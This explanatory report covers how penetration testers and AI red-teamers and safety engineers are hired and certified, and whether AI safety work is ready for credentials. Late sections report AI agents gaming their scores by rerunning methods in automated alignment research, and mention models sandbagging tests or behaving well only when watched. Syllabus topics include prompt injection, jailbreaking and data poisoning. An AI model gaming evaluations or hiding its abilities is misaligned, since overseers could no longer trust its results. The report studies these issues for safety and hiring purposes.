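One group of buyers now requires the council's titles. CHECK is the NCSC's scheme for companies that test the security of government systems. In November 2024 the NCSC replaced the scheme's list of approved exams with these titles. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires team leaders to have at least the Principal title in security testing and other testers to have the Practitioner title. Leaders had until 31 March 2025 to get theirs and other testers until 31 March 2026, according to CREST's *CHECK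 Team Leader and Member requirements are changing*.

Testers must still pass a recognised technical exam every three years to keep their title, according to CREST. The requirement applies only to CHECK work, so it resembles the US Defense Department's rule more than a medical licence. Ghana has gone further by making accreditation mandatory for people who work in security, according to ITPro's *Why does cybersecurity still struggle with professionalization?*.

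The government is also starting to use the titles for its own staff. In July 2026 the new security chief at the Department for Business and Trade described plans to match civil service jobs to the requirements for Practitioner, Principal and Chartered status. *A new cyber profession for government* (Dakin, 2026) presents this mainly as a career path for staff, and does not say that people without a title will lose their jobs.

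The UK Cyber Security Council wants the requirement to apply much more widely. Its trustees want all security professionals to have to register, and in January 2026 the council asked Parliament to mention its titles in 12 clauses of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would extend security duties to more companies, including those that run other firms' IT systems. The council said that its wording, under which companies and regulators would "have regard to" the titles, did not impose a single certification route. Yet in explaining one amendment, it wrote of "requiring risk management functions to be staffed by" people who hold the titles. A cautious company would probably have treated even the softer wording as a requirement, since hiring people with the titles would have been the easiest way to satisfy a regulator.

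A later proposal in the House of Lords would have made the council part of the regulatory system. Baroness Northover's amendment, in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would have the council accredit qualifications and audit whether regulated companies employ, or have access to, suitably certified people. The council earns money from awarding titles, so it would have a conflict of interest in checking whether companies use people who hold them. The amendment would make the council accountable to a government minister, which might restrain it but would not remove the conflict. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November 2026, and the bill was still going through Parliament that week, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

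### Reading the uptake

Low registration is good evidence that few buyers reward the title, but weak evidence about whether it identifies competent people. Even an excellent assessment would attract few candidates if contracts went to the lowest bidder. Buyers have reason to wait until more practitioners hold the title, and practitioners have reason not to pay for it until more buyers ask for it. Subsidies and mandates can break this deadlock, but Warwick CIM warn that compulsion may make practitioners see accreditation as a cost and a burden.

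Making titles compulsory would also make the register less useful as evidence of their value. The deadline for CHECK leaders fell on the last day of the year in which 386 people joined, so the rule probably contributed to that year's growth. If every regulated company had to employ titled staff, the register could grow to tens of thousands without anyone learning whether the titles improved security. It would be better evidence if clients who could hire anyone paid more for a chartered consultant, or if practitioners who paid the full fee themselves renewed.

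CHECK offers a more direct test. The companies' contracts must allow them to give the NCSC a copy of each report, so the NCSC could collect reports from before and after the two deadlines. Reviewers who did not know the dates could judge how accurately the testers described each weakness and how well they explained the repair. A large improvement would be surprising, because many of the testers would be the same people and would have passed the same exams. If the reports did not improve, testers and their employers would have paid for another credential without giving the government better tests.

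## How are AI red-teamers and safety engineers hired and certified today?

Penetration testers now need a title from the UK Cyber Security Council to test British government systems. People who test AI models for dangerous behaviour, or train models to avoid it, usually get their jobs by showing researchers what they can do. Training companies and professional bodies sell a growing number of AI credentials, but most are for security and compliance staff in ordinary companies.

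### A summer with a mentor

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a non-profit that pays people to work on a research project under an established AI safety researcher. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, that year's summer programme was to be its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows could work with Anthropic's Alignment Science team, with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, or with non-profits such as Redwood Research. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 98 fellows and 57 mentors for the year before. The ratio therefore fell from 1.7 fellows per mentor to 1.2, which should give mentors more time to see how each fellow works and so write a better-informed reference.

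Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 began with a general application that took an hour or two. Those who passed faced further checks between late January and March. MATS lists reference checks, coding tests, interviews and work tests, which are small samples of the job. The mix depended on the mentor. Until 2026 different parts of the programme reviewed applications separately, but MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* describes that summer's cohort as the first with a central review. A central review should treat applicants more consistently, although any blind spot the reviewers have will now affect every applicant.

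MATS says it looks for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook". In a call for applications that closed in September 2026, it welcomed technical researchers without machine learning experience if they could show strong reasoning and research potential. It also invited policy specialists with backgrounds in subjects such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear policy. A security professional could therefore apply based on that experience, but would still have to do well in the tests and interviews.

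MATS reports that 75% of the people who took part in its fellowship before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Many of them might have found such work anyway, since MATS chose them for their promise. That may not matter to employers, because if MATS selects well, the fellowship is a useful signal even if fellows learned nothing during it.

Fellows can also leave with a published paper. MATS counts more than 215 research publications in four years, with over 17,000 citations in total. As with a security flaw that a hacker publishes, strangers can check a paper's method and try to reproduce its result. It is harder to tell who deserves credit for a paper, because it may have several authors and a well-known mentor can attract citations to work that a fellow mostly did.

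The MATS fellowship is expensive to run. For summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing power, plus free housing, food and travel. The stipends and computing power alone would cost more than $5 million for 120 fellows. This funding lets people take part who could not afford an unpaid summer, which bounty hunters often have to risk, but the expense also limits the number of places. MATS says it moved to three fellowships a year in 2026 to expand its capacity. It still trains hundreds of people a year at most, whereas an exam can assess thousands.

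### Courses, trials and bounties

Many people take a course before they apply for a fellowship or a job. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is an intensive course in London that teaches programmers to build, train and examine AI models. Participants finish with their own project, which they can show to employers. BlueDot Impact runs shorter online courses that introduce the main risks from AI and the proposed remedies. Completing one shows interest and some background knowledge, but is little evidence of research ability.

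Some employers also use work trials, in which a candidate does the job for a few days or weeks before either side commits. Employers learn more from a trial than from an interview or a short test, and trials are harder to cram for because candidates don't know the tasks in advance. But trials favour candidates who can take time off from another job, and a small organisation can supervise only a few trials at once.

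AI safety employers tend to advertise for experience and skills. In its standard wording in 2025, Anthropic asked for a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience, and did not mention a certification. One company's wording doesn't show what the whole field requires, but it fits the pattern in security, where employers who could judge technical work themselves, such as @stake and Microsoft, hired hackers based on their record.

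AI companies also recruit outsiders for particular tests. When OpenAI invited people to join its Red Teaming Network in September 2023, it wanted experts in fields such as biology and law and did not require experience with AI. This makes sense for tests of dangerous knowledge, because a chemist can spot errors in a model's instructions for making a toxin that a skilled hacker might miss.

Bounties are open to more people, but they do not always show who is skilled, because a bounty hunter's record also depends on how strong the safeguards were. In one bounty that Anthropic described in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would make a guarded Claude model answer ten forbidden questions. None of them succeeded, which was encouraging for Anthropic but meant that looking only at winners could not distinguish the best participants from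 the worst.

Competitions with easier levels are better at distinguishing contestants by skill. Learn Prompting, a training company, organises HackAPrompt, in which contestants try to divert a language model from its instructions. A member of the team that won the first contest now gives a guest lecture in the company's course on AI red-teaming. A result in a public contest can therefore lead to standing in the field, much as a talk at Black Hat did for hackers in the 1990s.

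### The credentials on sale

People who work in security departments have a different set of certifications to choose from. Korinchak (2026), in *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role*, found no single best one and sorted them by whether the holder defends AI systems, attacks them, uses them to automate work or governs them.

ISACA launched its Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certification on 19 August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ISACA Launches AI-Centric Security Management Certification*. Only people who already hold the CISM or the CISSP can get it, as ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?* explains. Training Camp, which sells preparation courses, lists the price in *What Is AAISM* as $459 for ISACA members and $599 for others. Holders must complete 30 hours of continuing education over three years.

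CompTIA, which issues Security+, followed in February 2026 with SecAI+. CompTIA's *SecAI+* recommends but does not require three to four years in IT, including at least two in hands-on security. Candidates have 60 minutes for up to 60 questions, some of which ask them to perform a task, so the tasks must be short. ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+*, from another training company, lists the price as $359.

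Three of the exams are fully practical. The longest is Hack The Box's Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE). The company's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) describes a seven-day exam in which candidates attack the AI systems in a simulated company network. Candidates must also write a technical report to a commercial standard, according to Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*. The exam comes with an annual subscription, listed at $490 in Lablist's *HTB Certified Penetration Testing Specialist*, a guide to another of the company's exams.

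Learn Prompting's AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+) is a cheaper alternative that focuses on language models. Its 24-hour exam covers prompt injection (inserting instructions into the text a model processes), jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's restrictions) and defences against both. OffSec, the company behind the OSCP, also uses a 24-hour exam for its AI Red Teamer certification, the OSAI+. OffSec says an employee supervises the candidate throughout. The earliest exam date OffSec offered was 15 July 2026.

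The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, created the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) credential with Northeastern University. *Introducing TAISE* (Theimer, 2025) describes the exam as online, open-book and unproctored, so nobody checks who answers the questions or whether an AI model does. The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), from the privacy association IAPP, is for people who work in governance. Candidates can take the AIGP exam at a test centre or from home. It costs $649 for IAPP members and $799 for others (IAPP, *AIGP Exam*).

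| Credential | Issuer | Available | Price | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | IAPP | 2024 | $799 | 100 questions in 2¾ hours |
| AAISM | ISACA | August 2025 | $599, plus $50 to apply | 90 questions in 2½ hours |
| TAISE | Cloud Security Alliance and Northeastern University | October 2025 | $795 with course | 60 questions in 2 hours, unsupervised |
| SecAI+ | CompTIA | February 2026 | $359 | Up to 60 questions and tasks in 1 hour |
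| COAE | Hack The Box | April 2026 | About $490 with course | 7-day practical and report |
| OSAI+ | OffSec | July 2026 | From $1,749 with course | 24-hour supervised practical |
| AIRTP+ | Learn Prompting | On sale by November 2026 | $299, or $1,199 with course | 24-hour practical |

The prices are for non-members. They are hard to compare because some include months of teaching and others only one attempt at the exam.

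GIAC, the certification arm of SANS, is also adding AI credentials. Its *Artificial Intelligence* announced four for 2026, all with tasks on live systems. Korinchak reports that GIAC's exam for engineers who secure AI platforms has 54 questions in two hours and a pass mark of 65%. The exam for penetration testers of AI applications goes on general sale on 9 February 2027.

TAISE is closer to a certificate than to a certification. Candidates must buy the course to take the exam, which has six questions from each of the ten modules. The pass mark is 80% (48 out of 60), so a candidate could get every question wrong on two modules and still pass. One of those could be the introduction to AI security and safety, the only module with "safety" in its title. Even so, TAISE won an SC Award for the best professional certification programme of 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Trusted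 AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*. The title and the award may well impress an employer who cannot judge AI work.

The practical exams offer better evidence of skill. Hack The Box's COAE requires a week of attacks followed by a report, which is at least a sample of real work. But a week also gives the candidate plenty of time to get help from a friend or an AI agent. OffSec supervises its exam, which makes it harder to get help from a friend, though the exam is much shorter.

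Employers do not yet have much reason to demand any of these certifications. Training Camp reports that the AAISM does not count towards the US Defense Department's requirements, which created much of the demand for older certifications. Hack The Box says that AI expertise is becoming "a requirement for senior red teaming roles". That may be true, but a company can want AI expertise without wanting a certificate, and Hack The Box gains if employers treat the two as the same.

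### ISC2 builds an exam

ISC2 added questions on AI to all nine of its certifications in 2025. Its chief executive, Scott Beale, told Axios that members and employers kept asking for a separate AI certification (*New credential aims to measure AI security skills*, 2026). On 15 July 2026, ISC2 announced that it would develop a certification in AI security.

ISC2's *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026) said that the profession lacked a globally recognised standard for validating expertise in AI security. By then ISACA had been selling its AAISM certification for almost 11 months and CompTIA had been selling SecAI+ for five. ISC2 could fairly reply that neither was widely recognised yet, but it also had a commercial reason to enter the market before either gained that recognition.

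ISC2 divided the work into three phases, which ISC2's *Members at the Center of Building Our AI Security Certification* (2026) calls definition, development and delivery. In the definition phase, experts met in Alexandria, London and Singapore from August to decide what the job involves. They were to discuss established subjects such as risk management and data protection, along with several threats peculiar to AI:

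- prompt injection
- data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from
- model extraction, which means copying a model by studying its answers
- excessive agency, which means giving an AI agent more power than its task requires

Volunteers then write and review the questions, and others try them out in a pilot exam.

In July, more than 3,000 people were ready to take part in ISC2's AI security certification project, and by August ISC2 was advertising over 5,000 volunteers. Poireault (2026) reports in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* that some 10,000 had contributed to its surveys of the job by late October. ISC2 published the exam outline on 26 October, a little over three months after announcing the project. The founders of the CISSP took about three years to agree on its general contents, but they started almost from nothing, whereas ISC2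 now has staff, money and nine earlier exams to copy from. The faster schedule also leaves less time to reconsider what the job is.

The outline has six domains:

1. AI concepts and security fundamentals
2. AI governance, ethics, risk and compliance
3. AI data management, privacy and model security
4. secure AI architecture, engineering, and identity and access management
5. secure AI operations and incident response
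6. AI threats, testing and lifecycle management

ISC2 has announced the certification but has not given it final approval. In the summer its staff were still writing about what would happen "if it moves forward". In October Beale called it ISC2's tenth certification, although it "doesn't even have a name yet". ISC2 asked for 3,000 people to take a pilot exam in December 2026, and will launch the certification only if the pilot succeeds. Beale expected the launch in the first quarter of 2027, possibly in January, but had told Axios in July that even the pilot might not start until early 2027.

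Casey Marks, ISC2's chief operating officer, says the pilot will provide evidence on whether the exam measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly". With 3,000 candidates, ISC2 can identify poor questions, such as those that strong candidates get wrong more often than weak ones, but it cannot tell from the answers alone whether high scorers are better at protecting AI systems. The volunteers may also be more motivated and better prepared than the people who later pay for the exam, which would make the questions seem easier in the pilot than they are for those later candidates.

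ISC2 (2026) launched an AI Security Academy on 16 November, before the result was known, to train security professionals in AI security. If the certification goes ahead, ISC2 will both teach the subject and decide who is competent in it, as it already does for the CISSP.

### The invitation to CISSP holders

In one appeal for volunteers, ISC2 told CISSP holders, "You weren't there when the cybersecurity profession was defined," and called the new exam a chance to do for the next generation what earlier practitioners had done for them. ISC2 expected some to doubt whether they knew enough about AI to help, and answered "almost certainly yes".

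ISC2's main reason was that all eight domains of the CISSP now include AI, but people who passed the exam were not necessarily tested on it. Someone who earned the certification in 2015 answered questions written long before language models were in common use, and may not have studied AI since. Recent candidates have faced more AI questions, but an exam that broad cannot include very many.

A better reason is that much of AI security is ordinary security. A company that connects a chatbot to its customer records must decide who can see which records, keep logs, check its suppliers and know what to do when something goes wrong. CISSP holders have years of experience with all of this. ISC2 also argues that organisations need people who understand how AI affects privacy, compliance and business risk. A researcher who has spent five years studying how models work internally may know little about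 any of these.

This becomes a problem when ISC2 relies on such people to define what is new about the job. Elsewhere ISC2 says that professionals with expertise in both security and AI "remain relatively uncommon", yet 10,000 people contributed to its surveys. Many were probably security generalists with some contact with AI. If a survey averages everyone's ratings, theirs could easily outweigh the specialists'. Suppose 9,500 generalists rate the importance of a task such as "test whether a model hides what it can do" as 1 out of 5, because they never do it, and 500 specialists rate it 5. The average is 1.2, and the task drops out of the exam. If ISC2 gave the two groups equal weight, the average would be 3. Whether this happens depends on how ISC2 selects and weights its respondents.

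ISC2's figures on demand have a similar weakness. In one of its studies, 30% of respondents said their teams had built AI tools into their security work, and another 42% said they were testing or exploring them. Using AI for security is a different job from securing AI systems. Some respondents may do both, but the survey does not show how many employers need someone to secure AI systems.

The entry requirements favour people from security even more clearly. Candidates need four years of paid experience in security or AI-related work, at least two of them in security, plus a year in two or more of the exam's domains. Anyone with a current CISSP, or one of five other ISC2 certifications, is exempt from all these experience requirements. A certified security manager who has never worked on an AI system can therefore qualify by passing the exam, while an engineer who has spent five years testing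 models at an AI company might not qualify even after passing, unless ISC2 counts that work as security. The security requirement makes the certification harder for AI professionals to get, although Beale had told Axios that it could also appeal to them.

Closure theory would predict a rule like this, since it gives existing members an advantage in a new line of work. More innocent explanations are that the exemption saves effort, because ISC2 has already checked CISSP holders' experience, and that the certification is meant for the security profession. The exemption also makes the new exam easier to sell to CISSP holders. Whatever the motive, the credential does not prove to an employer that its holder has worked with AI.

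### Attacks, governance and what is missing

The practical exams test candidates on attacking AI systems that a company has already deployed. OffSec's syllabus for the OSAI+ course (2026) has eleven modules. Students learn to find the AI systems on a network, manipulate agents, impersonate one agent to another and plant false information in the documents a model consults. They also attack the servers that run the models and tamper with the data and components that go into them. In the final module, they combine these techniques to attack a simulated company. The COAE covers similar topics, plus privacy and defence.

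The other exams mix security controls with governance. CompTIA gives 40% of SecAI+ to securing AI systems, 24% to using AI for security work, 19% to governance and compliance, and 17% to basic concepts. ISACA divides the AAISM into governance (31%), risk management (31%), and technologies and controls (38%), and lists 22 tasks that a holder should be able to support. Most involve policies, inventories, suppliers and incident response, but one is to design and carry out testing of AI systems, and another is to oversee their inputs and outputs for safety, quality and robustness. The AIGP covers the responsible development, deployment and management of AI, including the laws that apply to it.

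This range of subjects is sensible for a bank with a customer chatbot. The bank did not build the model and probably cannot retrain it. It needs to know whether a stranger can trick the chatbot into revealing a customer's balance, who is responsible if that happens and which regulator to tell. Its security team seldom needs to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

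An AI safety engineer at the company that built the model does need to find that out, but none of the syllabuses and exam outlines described here lists it as a subject. They also don't list the detection of deceptive behaviour, such as a model that deliberately performs badly in a test or behaves well only when it appears that someone is watching. ISC2's sixth domain and ISACA's testing task are broad enough to include such work, but neither mentions it.

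Experimental design is also missing as a subject, although even an ordinary red-teamer needs some of it. If an attack works on one attempt in ten, a tester who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing it succeed, and might then report that the system resisted it. Learn Prompting comes closest to teaching the right habits. It tells candidates to record inputs and outputs, explain how to reproduce the result, and distinguish what they observed from what they assumed. It also asks them to consider which legitimate uses a defence might block.

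Testing for dangerous capabilities requires skill in experimental design as well as good habits. To learn whether a model helps amateurs with a biological task, an engineer might give 50 of them the model and another 50 only a search engine, and have experts mark the results without knowing who had which. If 15 people succeed with the model and 10 without it, that is only weak evidence that the model helps, because a gap at least that large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the model made no difference. The engineer has to know this before deciding how many people to recruit, and has to choose a harmless task similar enough to the dangerous one to stand in for it.

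Practical hacking exams also differ from this work because the examiner has planted weaknesses in the test system, so candidates know there is something to find and can stop when they have found it. A safety engineer may have to report that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and persuade sceptical colleagues that a better prompt, more attempts or a more skilled tester would not have revealed one. A longer syllabus would not remove this difference.

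## Is AI safety work ready for professional credentials?

Exam issuers could add the subjects their syllabuses leave out, such as experimental design and the detection of deceptive behaviour, but only if those subjects are settled enough to examine. One way to decide is to apply the National Academies' criteria for professionalising a security occupation, which allow knowledge to change as long as a core of it lasts long enough to test people on.

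The criteria apply to one occupation at a time, and AI safety includes at least four. Product testers attack AI systems that companies already use. Capability evaluators test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Safeguards engineers train models to refuse harmful requests and build filters around those models. Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems, including more capable future ones, do what people intend.

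| Criterion | Product testing | Capability evaluation | Safeguards engineering | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable knowledge | Mostly | Methods more than tests | Partly | No |
| Stable role | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Career ladder | Borrowed from security | Informal | Informal | Informal |
| Agreed ethics | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Deficiency a credential could remedy | Yes | Some | Little | Little |
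| Verdict | Ready for certification | Ready for courses and a code of conduct | Too early | Not ready |

Only product testers have a career ladder that many employers recognise, because they can use the existing one in information security. People usually enter the other three jobs through fellowships, courses and work trials, and each employer decides how they advance from there.

### Is AI red-teaming a branch of security?

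People who test AI products disagree about which field they belong to, and anyone writing a syllabus for them has to choose. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of what security red teams already do when they imitate a real attacker. An AI product is usually a model surrounded by ordinary software, and an attacker will target whichever is weaker. A shop's chatbot might resist every attempt to trick it and still leak customer records through a badly configured database. Security teams also have written rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing flaws and mature tools, which AI red teams mostly lack.

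Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on security red-teaming. None of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system or analysing it for ordinary vulnerabilities. This suggests that AI and security red-teamers each lack skills the other group has, which training and an exam could remedy. However, the split may partly reflect how the reviewers sorted the papers, and the review covered publications rather than practitioners.

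Those who want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI argue that it differs so much from other software that security's methods would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction, and that security has already absorbed the internet, cloud computing and connected devices. They concede that repairs differ greatly, since a small change to the code often fixes an ordinary flaw, while many AI weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have made little progress against images altered to fool classifiers, despite studying them for more than a decade. Security has a few flaws like this, such as Spectre, which stems from the design of modern processors. It copes with them by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence.

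In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI red-teaming should be much broader. They trace red-teaming to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century and see it as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. They criticize AI companies for mostly attacking models they have already built. In their view, a red team should start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance until the system is retired. The team should include policy experts, ethicists and people who know the setting where the system will operate. The paper also reports that the field has no consensus on the scope of AI red-teaming or how to assess it, and that most employees who do it know little about language, culture, history, law or ethics.

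A syllabus based on Sinha and colleagues would start with what a penetration tester learns, then add attacks on models, repeated trials and ways to report a flaw that nobody can fix. Candidates could demonstrate most of this in a practical exam. The wider view would add law, user behaviour and how organisations make decisions. An examiner might ask candidates to criticise a bank's plan for a chatbot that advises customers in debt, and two good answers could have little in common, which would make them hard to mark consistently. The wider view is also harder to turn into a credential for individuals. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming fundamentally a team exercise, so no one member would need to know all the subjects.

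The papers have more in common than their titles suggest. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to learn from security, and Sinha and colleagues would bring in virologists or psychologists when the risks require their expertise. The papers mostly describe different jobs, though. For example, someone should ask whether a bank needs a chatbot, but a different person can try to make the chatbot reveal a customer's balance.

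For the tester, the security syllabus is the better base because it provides lasting core knowledge and agreed rules on permission, scope and disclosure. A certification in testing AI products is therefore reasonable now, ideally added to a penetration testing credential. The certification should expire quickly, because accounts of the risks can become outdated quickly. In a 2025 paper, Sinha and colleagues wrote that misaligned systems, meaning ones that act against their developers' intentions, appeared to pose very little risk. Fifteen months later, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) pointed to recent incidents in which models had pursued their goals persistently and resourcefully, often with harmful side effects.

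### Evaluating dangerous capabilities

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates the evaluator's job. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October 2026. It sent preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It tested several versions, including an unreleased one without any biological safeguards. An early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the filters would have blocked the requests that the early version failed to refuse.

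This is skilled and useful work, but the tests go out of date quickly. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer revealed anything about what new models could do, although some harder ones still did. An exam on running the older tests would have certified people to use tests that no longer measured much.

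Evaluators also disagree about method. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field relies too much on fixed benchmarks and red-teaming, and should measure how much a model increases a user's ability to do harm. That requires trials with human participants, like the earlier example comparing amateurs with and without a model. Someone good at writing automated tests may never have recruited participants or designed a control group.

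The principles and methods of evaluation will outlast the current benchmarks, so a course could teach them now. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what the evaluators measured and which claims the result supports. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied statistics developed for human exams to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused, how truthful they were and how they handled harm that depended on context. An evaluator who did not know that benchmarks can overlap might run three that measure the same factor and report one weakness as three. For several benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions could replace the whole test.

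The evaluators' independence is a separate problem. SecureBio could test the versions without safeguards only because OpenAI provided them, and an evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason not to offend it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the science and the field's independence. A code of conduct could require evaluators to disclose who paid them and who could change the report. A certification exam would not make evaluators more independent, and its writers would have to choose between disputed methods. Courses and a code are therefore justified, but certification is premature.

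### Engineering safeguards

Safeguards are easier to grade. Artificial Analysis combines five tests into an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index covers both because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusals. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the testing company Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of breaking Astra's safeguards and a 95% chance of breaking Gemini's.

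An examiner could therefore give every candidate the same small model and computing budget, and score the improvement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a similar test on AI agents and human researchers in 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten measurable failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). They scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed, so raising a benchmark score from 40% to 70% counted as closing half the gap. They combined the benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, so closing 90% of one gap and 10% of another counted as 30%, instead of the 50% an ordinary average would give.

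Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of the ten failures for up to 48 hours. In each trial, an agent proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and saw its score. The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. All had at least a year's experience in AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%.

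The contest favored the agents because the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents kept the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which were bound to look good by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. But they also ran the agents 30 times with a researcher's idea as the starting point, and those runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150.

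A test with a clear score can still miss damage to a model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model less capable, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The models' scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. A candidate could pass a similar exam by damaging something the examiner barely measured.

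An exam in safeguards engineering is feasible, but it would mostly test work that employers can now give to AI agents. A credential also could not fix most of the deficiency. Safeguards fail partly because nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to attack, so no course can teach it. For now, employers would learn more about candidates from their own work tests, which they can change whenever the agents improve.

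### Alignment research

Agents can also do alignment research when the problem has a clear score. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, a team of nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap on one problem in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But many alignment questions have no clear score, including whether a model is deceiving its users and how a future system will behave. For those questions, researchers have to judge which projects are worth doing.

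*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experienced researchers agree on which research proposals are better. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four people scoring each one, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards it was 49%. Discussion helped only when researchers felt strongly confident, raising agreement in those cases from 59% to 68%. To build a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements in which the researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and they estimated human agreement with the resulting labels at 77%.

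An exam built from the 92 filtered pairs could identify experts, but only on easy decisions. If experts get 77% right and guessers get 50%, about 25 questions would give an 80% chance of telling an expert from a guesser. With unfiltered pairs, where experts get 53%, it would take more than 2,000. The "right" answer to each question is also only one confident researcher's opinion, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. A candidate with an unusual but correct view would lose marks, so the exam could make people think alike while the field's questions are still unsettled.

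A syllabus could settle few of the disagreements between researchers. In 26% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal or did not know about earlier work, and training might help with both. In 44%, the researchers had different expectations about how AI would behave or gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. A syllabus could resolve those disagreements only by declaring one side correct.

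Researchers might agree more under better conditions. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and sometimes worked outside their speciality. Such disagreement is not limited to safety research. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports that two experts' scores for 50 research proposals correlated at only 0.56. By the formula given earlier for exam reliability, the correlation between one such marker's scores and later performance could not exceed about 0.75. Averaging two markers' scores would raise the limit to about 0.85, so a panel could mark research proposals more reliably, but it would cost more.

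Alignment researchers have not agreed on ethics either. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that Anthropic could use a benchmark of research judgement to improve its models' general research skills. One of the benchmark's creators expected it to help safety research more than other AI research, but acknowledged the risk. Anyone writing a professional code would have to decide whether such work is required, allowed or forbidden. Alignment research is the least ready of the four jobs for credentials. A mentor who has spent several months watching someone choose and abandon projects can offer better evidence than an exam.

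### When AI can do the exam task

The parts of safety work that are easiest to test in an exam tend to be the parts that AI does best. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models could find their own route through it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might refuse. But hacking exams should be easier than this test because they usually contain planted weaknesses.

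By contrast, the best model on Baig and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and most others did no better than chance. The comparison with the human figure of 77% favours the researchers, because the people who supplied the labels had discussed the proposals and the models had not. Still, people may have the most to add in research judgement, which is also the hardest skill for examiners to mark.

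One answer, raised earlier for hacking exams, is to test how well a candidate checks an AI agent's work. Even experts sometimes miss problems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the research group Arcadia Impact, describes a researcher who knew the task well but missed that an AI agent had spent some of its time gaming its score.

An examiner could give candidates records of agents' work and ask them to find the cheating. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in most of those the agent had rerun the same method for another chance at a high score. Because cheating is rare, the exam would have to penalise false alarms heavily. A candidate who caught 90% of the 39 cases but also flagged 5% of the legitimate methods would flag about 113 methods in total, and only 31% of those would be correct.

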